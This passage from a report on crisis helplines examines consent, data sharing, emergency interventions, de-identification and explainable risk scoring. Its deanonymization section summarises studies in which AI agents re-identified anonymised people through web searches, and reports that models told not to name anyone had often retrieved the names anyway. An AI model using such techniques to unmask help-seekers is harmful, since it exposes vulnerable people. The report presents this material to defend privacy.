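Dena Trujillo, the charity's current chief executive, has since defended its record in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025). She describes the relationship with Loris as "open and public", adds that the charity made no financial gain from it, and points out that Loris did not exist during the charity's 2016–17 pilot of data sharing with academics. But Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2024) write in *Science and Ethics Advance Through Publication, Critique, and Refinement* that none of the outside experts on the pilot's data advisory board had a role in Loris or "even knew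 about" it.

UK conversations were apparently not involved, since Shout and Crisis Text Line both told the BBC that Shout's data had not gone to Loris. Crisis Text Line had asked Loris to delete the data, but the charity's announcement did not mention models trained on it. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from businesses, but this doesn't settle whether the AI still contained anything learned from crisis conversations. The analytics company Contentsquare (2025) completed its purchase of Loris in October 2025.

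### The charity's policy in 2026

Crisis Text Line's current policy, updated on 17 April 2026, limits when the charity may share information that identifies someone, but allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". The policy does not restore the promise of 2016, and its wording would permit another agreement like the one with Loris. Trujillo's assurance that the charity has never made money from "personally identifiable information" does not cover the Loris data, which the charity considered anonymous.

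The charity keeps identifying information for up to seven years, then deletes or anonymises it. It keeps non-identifiable data indefinitely. A help-seeker can text DELETE to ask the charity to remove identifying details and transcripts, but the charity cannot take back anonymised data that it has already shared. It may refuse requests that would take unreasonable technical effort, conflict with a law enforcement matter or interfere with running the service.

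Shout's rules are similar. It keeps messages for up to seven years after the last contact and anonymised data indefinitely, and shares anonymised data with "carefully selected partners". In November 2023 it stopped relying on consent as its main legal basis for using new conversations. This change is arguably more candid than treating a first text message as agreement, although it gives help-seekers no more say.

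### Consent during a crisis

For consent to mean much, a person has to understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. At twenty to midnight on Thursday, Callum is unlikely to open a link to a legal document, let alone consider what a software company might do with his words in three years. He also can't easily refuse, because Crisis Text Line's policy tells anyone who disagrees with it not to use the service. Writing about her own charity, boyd says that "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent".

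Some help-seekers are children, and research involving children faces stricter rules. Other people also appear in the record without having agreed to anything, such as the aunt, late brother and counsellor in Callum's transcript. Reierson objects that his words as a volunteer became research data. Trujillo replies that volunteers had accepted a policy that disclosed this. The current *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the charity keeps a record of volunteers' conversations.

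A fuller explanation at the start would make consent more meaningful, but if it drove people away, as a single triage question did at suicide.ca, some of them might die. After the Loris dispute, Crisis Text Line added a short summary to its terms and promised to test better ways to ask for consent without making it harder to reach a counsellor.

The helpline could instead ask for consent a week later, when Callum could read a short request about a named use of his conversation and refuse without losing any help. But few people would answer. In Althoff and colleagues' study, only about a fifth of conversations had a usable reply to a much simpler question. If the people in most danger were the least likely to reply, researchers relying on later consent would miss the conversations they most needed. The request could also reveal that Callum had contacted the helpline if somebody else saw his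 phone.

Deletion on request avoids that problem by keeping everyone's data unless they object. Crisis Text Line's board chose a codeword for this, and the charity trained counsellors to explain it to anyone who asked. The protection therefore depends on help-seekers knowing that reuse happens and asking how to stop it. Deleting the transcript also removes a record that might help the next counsellor. It would be better to let people keep the record but refuse its reuse. Texting STOP to Crisis Text Line only ends the messages. Shout's notice lists a right under UK law to object to the use of personal information, but people have to write in to exercise it.

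Another reply is that independent reviewers can protect people who are in no state to protect themselves. Eysenbach (2025) defends this approach in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. He edits the journal that published Crisis Text Line's account of its research pilot. He accepts that hardly anyone reads terms of service, but argues that ethics boards can weigh the risks of each study and may waive consent when the data are de-identified. Since 2023, an ethics board has also overseen the charity's in-house research.

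Ethics review of this kind has two weaknesses. Pisani and colleagues, who also defend it, acknowledge that university boards often decide that work on data without identifying details is not human subjects research. A board that decides this may give little further thought to what the help-seekers would have wanted. Boards also protect people only from the uses they review. The charity's ethics committee vetted academic proposals, but the charity made its agreement with Loris outside that process. Eysenbach notes that many companies have no such board, and lists further safeguards from recent research, including openness about how data are used, ways to withdraw data, and a role for the people affected in designing studies.

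The value of research is the best argument for allowing some reuse without individual consent. According to Trujillo, about two-thirds of the help-seekers who answer the charity's survey have no access to professional mental health support, so clinics would know little about them. Researchers have used the charity's data to study the effects of a hurricane and a school shooting. Imperial College London's *Part 6*, the data appendix to a report on Shout, covers almost 3.5 million conversations. Helplines also need past conversations to find out whether a model misses people in danger, and tests such as PsyCrisisBench would be impossible without them.

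This argument is much stronger for some uses than for others. Helplines can reasonably reuse conversations to improve the service or do public research if they provide independent review, plain notice and an easy way to opt out, because requiring individual consent would leave large gaps in the evidence. There is no comparable justification for using what people wrote in a crisis to build a commercial product. Eysenbach cites research showing that people trust commercial uses of health data less than research uses. For a product like Loris's, it seems a helpline should at least get people's clear consent after the crisis has passed.

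### Emergency intervention without consent

Helplines also override consent when they send police or an ambulance to someone who has refused. Leigh and colleagues describe the procedure on 988, where counsellors must ask every help-seeker about recent suicidal thoughts and any attempt to harm themselves that day. If either answer is yes, they assess the person's desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers", meaning sources of support. When they judge someone to be at imminent risk, they must start an emergency intervention, with or without consent, and the service may try to trace the person's location.

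Crisis Text Line and Shout both describe sharing a person's details as a last resort, after trying to agree a safety plan with them. At Shout, a qualified mental health professional makes that decision. If Callum swaps his shift and arranges to stay with his aunt, the helpline probably no longer has a reason to call anyone.

Nobody outside the service can say how often 988 intervenes against someone's wishes. Its officials say fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. KFF counts 15.8 million calls up to March 2026, and 2% of those would be about 316,000, including calls where the caller wanted an ambulance. Starting in 2022, Leigh and colleagues asked 988's overseers for figures on non-consensual interventions but did not get them.

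They argue that the 2% figure is a serious underestimate, citing a 2022 survey in which crisis lines sent police after an average of 3.6% of calls across 21 states. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a few high figures pulled up the average (the median was 2.0%) and the survey included centres outside 988. The wide range, from no police dispatches to 17.3% of calls, is more troubling because it suggests that a help-seeker's chance of a police visit may depend heavily on where they live.

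The criticism from Leigh and colleagues is partly about harm. Their interviewees described police violence, forced medication, involuntary hospital stays and sexual assault after helplines sent emergency responders. Some later lost jobs or had stronger thoughts of suicide. Several said losing control over what happened to them made their crisis worse. Even people who never experience an intervention may hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid one.

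Leigh and colleagues also doubt that counsellors can identify the right people. They cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals' risk assessments predicted suicide no better than chance. This is a good reason not to send police just because somebody belongs to a high-risk group. The criticism is weaker when a person has already begun an attempt, because the counsellor then has to recognise an emergency rather than predict one. But 988 also assesses people who have not begun an attempt, and the criticism applies more strongly to them.

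The main argument for intervening is that death is irreversible, while a survivor can still recover and complain about how they were treated. The 988 network describes these interventions as part of its life-saving work. In boyd's view, a threat to life can outweigh the ideal of consent, although she also supports efforts to rely less on emergency dispatch. Some staff and volunteers also have legal duties to report.

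No one knows how many lives such interventions save. Leigh and colleagues find little or no evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, but their interviews cannot show what would have happened without the interventions. Crisis Text Line often cannot know whether an intervention saved a life, because emergency responders do not always tell it whether the person survived. The case for intervening is still strong when a suicide attempt is under way, but it weakens as the danger becomes more distant or less certain.

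### When a model's rating starts the process

The published policies of Shout and Crisis Text Line describe using automated analysis to order the queue, not to call the police. A risk flag raised during a conversation could still lead to an intervention by bringing in a supervisor who would not otherwise have looked at the conversation.

If a helpline sent police automatically in response to flags as unreliable as those in the Hangzhou example, nine in ten visits would be to people who were not at high risk. Having a supervisor decide prevents most of that harm, provided she feels free to disagree with the flag. That may be difficult, because if she dismisses a flag and the person dies, the log will show that she dismissed a warning, while the helpline may never hear about the harm done by sending police to somebody who was safe.

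A rating is also harder for the help-seeker to answer than a question. When the counsellor asks Callum about Saturday, he can explain that he has changed his plans, but he can't correct a flag he doesn't know about. A model that reads the whole transcript might keep rating him as high-risk because of what he wrote at midnight, even after he and the counsellor have dealt with it. Somebody should therefore raise the concern with him, in ordinary words, before calling anyone.

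Leigh and colleagues want every helpline conversation to begin with a warning that emergency intervention is possible. A helpline whose software can prompt an intervention would have to explain that too. Some people would then choose their words more carefully, which would give the model less information. Not telling callers about the software might make its ratings more accurate for a while, but only by exploiting the trust that leads people to call.

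Automated ratings might also prevent some unnecessary interventions. If centres respond very differently to similar conversations, a model could help managers find the centres that call the police unusually often. Managers would need to record whether a flag prompted each intervention, whether the help-seeker agreed to it and what happened afterwards.

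## Removing identities and keeping data under the helpline's control

Privacy notices set out who may read a conversation. Technical protections limit how much those readers learn and how many copies of the text could be stolen or misused. A helpline needs several of these protections, because one that hides Callum's identity from a researcher may not protect him from a software company or a colleague who looks up his record.

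### Finding and replacing identifiers

De-identification is usually the first step. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* separates direct identifiers, such as a name or address, from indirect ones, which identify a person only in combination. Software is much better at finding direct identifiers. Pattern rules catch phone numbers and email addresses, and a model trained for the task labels the names of people, places and organisations.

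*CARE* (2026), a study of a system that suggests replies to counsellors, used both methods on Hebrew and Arabic crisis chats. It applied name recognition first, then filters for remaining details such as phone numbers in local formats. The Lebanese researchers also had to remove phone numbers from their audio file names, which are easy to overlook. For PsyCrisisBench, the test built from Hangzhou's helpline calls, people checked every transcript by hand.

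The software then has to replace what it removed. A label such as NAME is the simplest choice, but a label such as BROTHER keeps more of the meaning. Made-up names help hide any real name the software misses, because a reader can't easily tell it from the false ones around it. Replacing "Saturday" with "in two days" hides the date but keeps the urgency, which solves part of the Monday reviewer's problem.

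### How much the software misses

The best tools find nearly all identifiers in hospital records. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) trained nine models on 1,000 clinical notes and tested them on British, Australian and Canadian variants. The models found between 93% and 99% of identifiers, and the small specialised models generally did better than the language models. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) left names in 4 of 3,000 emergency department notes.

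But one missed name can be enough to identify someone. If software finds each identifier 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 55% chance of finding every identifier in a transcript that contains 30. *RedactOR* (2025) therefore reports a stricter measure, the share of records in which a tool found every identifier. Three tools scored 77%, 82% and 89%.

Personal details are harder to find in conversations than in hospital notes. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write dialogues in 11 languages, including therapy sessions and emergency calls, and trained a small model to find the personal details. Its average F1 score was 0.89 on the written dialogues. A second version, trained and tested on software transcripts of dialogues read aloud by a synthetic voice, scored 0.86. On ten real phone calls between friends and relatives,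 both models scored only about 0.73. Part of that drop is harmless, because a postcode labelled as an account number counts as an error even though the model would still hide it. Ignoring such labelling errors raises the score to about 0.84.

Nicknames are particularly hard to detect. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports a method that found between 61% and 100% of identifiers, depending on the type. The method looked for names already in the case database, which did not list nicknames. Helplines have the same difficulty, since people in distress rarely refer to relatives by their full legal names. The Lebanese study did not report how many identifiers its software missed, so the best available figures come from other kinds of text.

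Software can also remove too much. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared nine models on 3,650 UK clinical records. The best performed almost as well as the clinicians, but smaller language models often deleted harmless text or invented new text. Even correct removal can cause problems. Roller and colleagues' rules treat weekdays, jobs, family relationships and medicines as identifying, so software that applied them strictly would leave the Monday reviewer with the same problem as before.

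### A message with every name removed

Suppose Callum had written this:

> I'm Callum, I work at Pryce's Pharmacy in Elmsworth. Saturday is a year since Danny's van went into the river after the carnival. I was meant to be driving. Mum won't let the rugby club take his photo down.

A good de-identification tool might store this:

> I'm NAME, I work at ORGANISATION in PLACE. DATE is a year since NAME's van went into the river after the carnival. I was meant to be driving. Mum won't let the rugby club take his photo down.

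The tool has removed every name and would score perfectly on many tests. But the helpline's record still shows when the conversation took place, which dates the accident to within a few days. A search for local news about a van, a river and a carnival would turn up the driver's name, and a death notice would probably name his brother. Anybody from the town could identify them both without searching.

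A safer version would say that a close relative died in an accident, that the anniversary is in two days, and that the writer feels responsible. This keeps the loss, the timing and the guilt, which a reviewer needs, and gives a stranger very little to search for. Callum's mother might still recognise him. The reviewer also can't see his actual words. Deciding what to generalise in each message is slow when people do it, and software can't yet do it reliably.

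### Language models that identify the writer

Until recently, connecting the van to the death notice took a patient human investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this kind of work with web searches. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, and gave the agent a description of each with the obvious identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most. The low cost matters more for helplines, because a thief with thousands of transcripts could afford to try many of them.

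Researchers can rarely check such guesses about anonymous people. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public details about real people, so that they knew who each interview described. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three openly available models still did so in 15% to 28% of cases without web access, using only what they had learned in training.

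Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified.

| Change to the transcript | Share of characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
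| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking, the standard method, helped least. At least one of the 12 attackers still found the right person for 85.3% of the masked interviews. False details worked best on average, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details would still be a poor choice for a helpline, because a reviewer could not trust the facts in the transcript.

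The 85.3% figure comes from people with public profiles whom a model had already identified, so it doesn't measure the risk to a typical help-seeker. Wen and Li tested 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work and found 43 matches that held up when checked, or 3.4%. Most people who contact a helpline have published less about themselves than the scientists and writers in those interviews, so their risk of being identified by a stranger is probably nearer 3.4%. The risk is much higher for someone like Callum, whose loss was in the local news.

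A helpline should also be careful about giving its own models web access. Telling the models not to identify anyone cut the average to 21.6%, more than any change to the text. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had retrieved the name in its searches. Searches can also pass details of a conversation to a search company. A model that rates or summarises transcripts has no obvious need for web access, so the simplest protection is to switch that access off.

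De-identification therefore works well against casual recognition, so an analyst or trainer who reads the masked transcript won't learn Callum's name by accident. It protects him much less against someone who is trying to find him, and almost not at all against people who know his story, so helplines still need to control who gets de-identified text.

### Why recordings are harder

A phone call contains the same names and events as a text conversation, plus the caller's voice, which friends, colleagues and software can recognise. To remove a name from a recording, software has to find it in the transcript, then silence the matching audio. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes this method for French audio. If the transcript has the name wrong, the software may leave it audible. *RedactOR* added a second check of clinical recordings, which caught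 several names that the first check had missed.

Silencing the names in a recording does not disguise the speaker's voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that do. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate of an attacker's voice-matching software when it is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject matches at the same rate. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing. The rate was 4.6% on undisguised speech.

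The strongest disguise turned speech into text and had a synthetic voice read it out, which raised the equal error rate to 49.5%. It also removed most of the emotion. Software that recognised four emotions with 71% accuracy in the original speech was only 30.6% accurate on the disguised speech, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy for sadness was close to zero. Another system kept emotion recognition at 61% accuracy, but its equal error rate was only 34.5%. These tests used audiobooks and actors, so they may not predict how well either system would handle a crying caller.

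Voice disguises can also protect speakers less well than tests suggest. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to attack seven of these disguises, and the best attackers cut the error rates in identifying speakers by 25% to 44%. A recording that is safe to release today may become identifiable when someone builds better matching software.

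Even a perfect voice disguise does not hide a caller's way of talking. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* that software could match speakers across phone calls by vocabulary and turns of phrase after a synthetic voice had replaced the real one. The matches improved as the software got more of the conversation, which is a problem for helplines because their calls are long. When a language model paraphrased the transcripts, the software's matches were roughly as accurate as guesses, and a model small enough to run locally paraphrased about as well as a large commercial one for this purpose. However, the matching software had not been trained on paraphrased speech, and paraphrasing can change the words that a risk assessment depends on.

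The safest approach is usually to keep the recordings inside the service and give researchers only the redacted text, as the Lebanese helpline did. This may make risk ratings only slightly less accurate, since Rao and colleagues found that adding sound to the words did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Running models on the helpline's own computers

A helpline can also run the language model locally, on a computer that it or its hospital controls, so that no outside company needs to receive the conversation. It can do this with an open model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download it.

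PsyCrisisBench gives the best measurements of how much accuracy a helpline loses by using an open model it can run itself instead of a closed one. The best closed model scored 0.904 on overall risk, no better than the open QwQ-32B. The closed models were clearly better only at assessing mood.

To make local models cheaper, Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small one on 520 calls from the previous year. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary modern laptop. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score for overall risk from 0.720 to 0.886, close to that of models many times its size, and its score for suicide plans from 0.620 to 0.753.

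The researchers selected those 520 calls, about half of them high-risk, from 16,573 calls. A small helpline might need several years to gather as many high-risk examples.

A helpline can also compress a larger model by storing its parameters less precisely. Compressing QwQ-32B cut its memory use from 31.3 to 9.5 GB, while its F1 score for overall risk fell from 0.882 to 0.857. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. The memory figures are probably averages per card across the researchers' two graphics cards, because 32 billion parameters take up about 64 GB at normal precision. If so, the compressed model needs about 19 GB in total, which fits on one high-end desktop card.

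The small model's success may not carry over to other helplines. In Lebanon, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, fine-tuned on 237 Arabic calls, found 5 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test, while the 70-billion-parameter Arabic model found 12. Hangzhou had more than twice as many training calls and far longer transcripts, and the model may also handle Chinese better than spoken Lebanese Arabic. A helpline would have to test a small model on its own conversations before relying on it.

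Local deployment keeps the model's maker from reading conversations, but it doesn't stop a curious employee, a contractor with an administrator's password or a criminal who breaks into the helpline's network. Those risks may grow, because a small charity is unlikely to secure its computers as well as a large technology company does. The helpline also needs someone available to fix the server when it fails at night or on a weekend.

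### Sending text out under contract

A helpline can instead use a commercial model and restrict by contract what the provider may do with its data. The default terms can be permissive. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, a study of psychotherapy transcripts, warns that OpenAI may store text entered into ChatGPT for up to 30 days and disclose it in response to legal requests.

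A helpline can ask the provider not to train on its conversations, which should keep them out of future models, and not to store them, which would leave much less for a thief or a court to obtain later. But the provider's computers still have to process readable text, and the helpline can't easily check that nothing remains. Providers also often monitor for dangerous content, and messages about suicide are likely to be flagged. A contract that makes an exception for staff to review flagged text could therefore expose the most sensitive conversations.

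Deng and colleagues transcribed the calls locally and removed identifiers by hand, then sent the transcripts to 26 closed models through their makers' interfaces and to some of the open models through companies' online platforms. Callers had heard a recorded message saying that the helpline would record the conversation and document it anonymously for research and service improvement. Few would have guessed that their transcripts could be sent to many different companies.

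This approach suits research better than live use. Nobody can check Callum's messages for identifiers by hand while he waits for a reply, so a helpline that sends live text to an outside model has to rely on automatic removal, the contract, or both. The open and closed models performed similarly on risk, so local deployment seems the better default for rating conversations, at least for helplines with the technical staff. Using an outside model under contract is easier to justify for tasks where local models do clearly worse.

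### What a trained model can reveal

Another risk is that a language model fine-tuned on real conversations can memorise passages and reproduce them later, even after the helpline has deleted the originals.

Researchers measure this by prompting the model with what an attacker might know and checking whether the output matches the training text. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 378,035 medical notes that still contained patients' names. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) matched the patient's notes.

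The result depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. Given only public facts such as age, job and marital status, the model reproduced very little memorised text and did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. When the researchers added details that an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic), 95.9% of the outputs contained memorised text.

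Ronaghi and colleagues also tested whether the model revealed diagnoses in different words. A model might guess a condition from a patient's age and sex without having memorised anything, so they compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. Given the appointment details, the model distinguished training patients who had had an abortion from those who had not, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV, the score was 0.82.

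About 36% of the copied text was standard wording that was not revealing, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Doctors also copy old text into new records, and models memorise repeated text more readily. Most helpline conversations happen once, but people who contact a helpline many times and tell the same story may be both the most exposed and the easiest to recognise.

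Removing names before training takes away the attacker's most useful prompt, but someone who knew about the van and the carnival could try those words instead. The training method also affects how much a model memorises. Ronaghi and colleagues' model learned to predict the text of the notes, whereas the Lebanese models learned only to predict the one-word answer to a question about risk, which encourages much less memorisation of what callers said. A model that drafts replies has to produce sentences, so it needs more careful testing than one that outputs only a label.

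### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set without Callum's. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including Callum's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without his data, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0, the probabilities with and without his data differ by no more than δ. If ε is 1, any outcome can be about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formal guarantee is weak, although the method may still reduce leakage in practice.

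The allowance δ should be far below one divided by the number of people in the data. A method that picked one of 10,000 help-seekers at random and published that person's whole record would still satisfy the definition with ε at 0 and δ at 1 in 10,000.

Ordinary training takes a batch of conversations, works out how each one would change the model's parameters, and applies the average change. The private version shrinks any conversation's change that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to their sum before updating the model. Software adds up the privacy loss from each batch, and training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε and δ.

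This works because no single conversation can change the model by more than the limit, and the noise hides a change of that size. The noise can also hide rare warning signs. Suppose 1.25% of calls are high-risk, as in Hangzhou. A batch of 400 calls would then include about five high-risk ones. If only one of them contains a particular warning sign, it can change the model by at most one unit, and noise with a typical size of one unit can easily hide that change. A pattern found in 200 calls can change the model by up to 200 units, so the noise will barely affect it. The model could therefore keep good overall accuracy while getting worse at recognising unusual high-risk callers.

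More batches would let the rare signal build up, but each one uses more of the privacy allowance. Showing the model the high-risk calls more often would similarly weaken privacy for the people in those calls.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. Methods applied after training gave more consistent trade-offs between privacy and usefulness, but they lack differential privacy's guarantee.

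The guarantee also has limits. If Callum has texted three times, the helpline must treat all three conversations as one person's data for the guarantee to cover him fully. If his aunt contacts the helpline about him, his guarantee does not cover what she says, because her conversation is not counted as his data. Differential privacy also limits only what somebody can learn from the trained model, so it does not protect the stored transcripts or the new messages that the model reads each night.

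### Synthetic conversations

A helpline could avoid sharing real conversations by having a language model write artificial ones. These are useful for training volunteers and testing software. How private they are depends on the material the model used to write them.

Roller and colleagues started from invented people and situations, so their dialogues can't expose a real help-seeker. But the dialogues are also less realistic. Reviewers complained of repeated names and near-identical plots, and the models did noticeably worse on real phone calls. A risk model trained on such dialogues might learn how a language model describes a crisis and miss how people like Callum write about one.

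Rewriting real conversations gives more realistic results but brings back the privacy problem. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, used software and human reviewers to alter real users' conversations, aiming to remove combinations of details that could identify someone while keeping the emotional tone. The paper does not report what share of identifying details this process caught.

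A language model wrote all of Wen and Li's interviews, and human judges could not tell them from real ones. The best attackers still identified nearly half the people described, because the details came from real lives. A helpline that wants to publish synthetic conversations should base them on invented cases, or else test them against the same kind of attack.

### Deletion and access logs

Of these measures, only deleting a conversation protects it from every later reader, and deletion fails if other copies exist or a model has memorised the text. Backups, exported research files, alerts that quote messages, and text held by a provider all need to be deleted by the same deadline as the original.

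The right deadline for deleting data depends on why the helpline keeps it. A counsellor may need Callum's safety plan if he texts again next month, and a supervisor may need the full transcript for a few weeks to review a disputed flag. Neither purpose requires keeping his exact words for seven years, the maximum at both Crisis Text Line and Shout. A helpline could keep the plan and the risk rating for longer and delete the transcript sooner. But then nobody could recheck an old rating against what he wrote, or use the conversation to test a newer model.

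Access logs help address misuse by people who are allowed into the system but have no good reason to open a particular record. If a counsellor from Callum's town looks him up out of curiosity, the log records who opened his conversation and when. Logging deters snooping and helps a helpline work out what a thief took, but it can't undo a breach of privacy. It also works only if somebody checks the log, for example by asking staff why they opened records of people they never spoke to. The log should identify records by number and leave out the messages, or it becomes another copy of the conversations that the helpline has to protect.

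## Explaining a risk rating through scoring rules and word-level attribution

People need different explanations of why the model flagged a conversation, depending on what they have to do next. Callum's counsellor has very little time and needs to see the message behind the flag so she can decide what to ask him. The supervisor wants to know whether the model misread something, so she also needs the messages around it. An auditor looks for patterns across thousands of ratings, such as higher ratings for people who mention their religion, and learns more from totals than from any one conversation. If Callum wants to contest the rating, he needs to know which facts it depended on and what would have changed it. The law in some places may entitle him to part of this information.

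To explain a risk rating, a helpline can produce it with an explicit scoring rule, build a model from features that people can read, or calculate afterwards how much each word changed an opaque model's rating. It can also ask a language model for written reasons, but those may not be what produced the rating.

### The Hangzhou scoring rule

The Hangzhou helpline already has a rule for deciding which callers are at high risk. It is based on a 20-item questionnaire, which Deng and colleagues print in full. Eleven items cover depression, including low mood, sleep, appetite and concentration. Most of the rest cover suicidal thoughts, plans, earlier attempts and other risk factors.

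Callers who have suicidal thoughts are high-risk if they also have a specific plan. If they have no plan, they get points for other risk factors and are high-risk with a score of 5 or more. Rao and colleagues give that threshold, as does *Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status* (Wei and Song, 2023).

Callum would be rated high-risk because he has a plan. Ruth, another invented caller, is 58 and has thought about ending her life but has no plan, so her rating depends on her score.

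| Risk factor | Points available | Ruth's answer | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier suicide attempt or self-harm | 1 | Attempted suicide in her thirties | 1 |
| Suicide or self-harm by someone she knows | 1 | None | 0 |
| Little hope for the future, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Serious illness, major life event or substance misuse in the past month | 1 | Lost her job three weeks ago | 1 |
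| Depression | 1 if moderate, 2 if severe | Severe | 2 |
| Total | 6 | | 5 |

The table fully explains Ruth's high-risk rating. A supervisor can check each answer, and Ruth can correct any that are wrong. The table also shows how close the decision was. If she had lost her job six weeks ago, she would have scored 4, below the threshold, though she might be in just as much danger.

Anyone who reads the rule can find its weaknesses. For example, a caller without at least moderate depression can score at most 4, so someone with suicidal thoughts, no plan and only mild depression can't be rated high-risk, whatever else has happened to them. Finding a similar weakness in a neural network could take hundreds of test cases.

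The rule is also strict. Wei and Song studied 15,580 calls from adult women between 2019 and 2022. Of these callers, 1,937 had suicidal thoughts, 91 had a plan and 121 were high-risk. If staff applied the rule as written, at least 30 of the 121 must have qualified on points, because only 91 callers had a plan.

Staff don't always seem to follow the scoring rule, under which a caller can't be high-risk without suicidal thoughts. In Rao and colleagues' data, 26 of the 526 high-risk calls had no suicidal thoughts on record. The rule doesn't explain these ratings. They could be recording errors or deliberate exceptions, since counsellors use their clinical judgement when they fill in the record.

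Other helplines have equally clear rules that give different answers. Clear rules make these disagreements easy to see, but they don't settle which helpline is right. Chen and colleagues describe Beijing's 12-factor scale, which runs from 0 to 16, with high risk starting at 8. Suicidal thoughts and plans together contribute at most 4 points. Callum's plan would make him high-risk in Hangzhou, but in Beijing he would need at least 4 more points from factors such as severe depression or recent stress. In the Lebanese study, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, a call is high-risk if the caller has thought of a method, has some intention to act, or has a specific plan and intends to carry it out. Ruth's call would not qualify unless she had thought of a method or had some intention to act.

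### A model that fills in the answers

A language model could answer each item on the questionnaire from the transcript and attach the message that supports each answer. If it entered "yes" for Ruth's earlier attempt, for example, it would show the sentence in which she mentioned it. The counsellor would confirm or correct the answers, and ordinary software would then add up the points under the scoring rule to produce the rating.

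The model would also need a way to record that a question hasn't come up. The Lebanese helpline has separate codes for questions that staff did not ask, that the questionnaire's logic skipped, and that callers did not answer. In Beijing, a caller who leaves more than five items unanswered gets no score. If software treated every missing answer as "no", Ruth would look safe early in the call because the counsellor hadn't yet asked about her past. A list of unanswered questions would be more useful, because it would tell the counsellor what to ask next.

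This arrangement makes the final calculation fully explainable. It does not show how the model interpreted Ruth's sentence, but a person can compare the answer with the sentence in a few seconds.

The main drawback is that errors in the answers compound. Ruth is rated high-risk only if the model correctly records her suicidal thoughts, earlier attempt, lack of hope, job loss and severe depression. If it gets each of these right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time. A mistake in the other direction could occasionally offset a missed answer, but a counsellor's corrections are a much better safeguard.

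The results from PsyCrisisBench suggest a similar problem. Deng and colleagues had the models rate overall risk directly. Their instructions described high risk as an immediate and severe crisis that needs urgent intervention, but did not include the scoring rule. The best models were clearly worse at identifying suicide plans than at rating overall risk. Since a plan alone can decide the rating, applying the rule to a model's uncorrected answers might well be less accurate than using its direct rating.

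### Features that people can read

A questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Another approach is to score the whole conversation on named themes, such as hopelessness or loneliness, and train a model on those scores.

Low and colleagues used a list of words and phrases for 49 suicide risk factors. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the list and clinicians checked it. The simplest method counts matches, so a loneliness score of 2 means the software found two phrases from the loneliness list.

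Because exact matching misses rewordings, they also tried construct-text similarity. Software splits the conversation into clauses and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each risk factor, it then finds the clause closest in meaning to the clinicians' typical phrases. "I'm in everyone's way" could score highly for feeling like a burden even if nobody had listed that phrase.

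The researchers first tested whether these methods could recognise 13 types of problem, such as bullying or grief, in Crisis Text Line conversations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random conversation about the problem higher than a random one about something else. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. A simple model trained on phrase counts from 4,000 conversations averaged 0.86. Gemma 7B, a small open language model given only an instruction, averaged 0.82.

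The conversations were too sensitive to send to commercial models, so Low and colleagues tested those models on public Reddit posts instead. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both averaged 0.91 without any training examples, and the phrase counts averaged 0.93 with 4,000 examples. Newer language models would probably do better. The Reddit task is also easier for a word list than rating suicide risk, because problems such as eating disorders have distinctive vocabularies.

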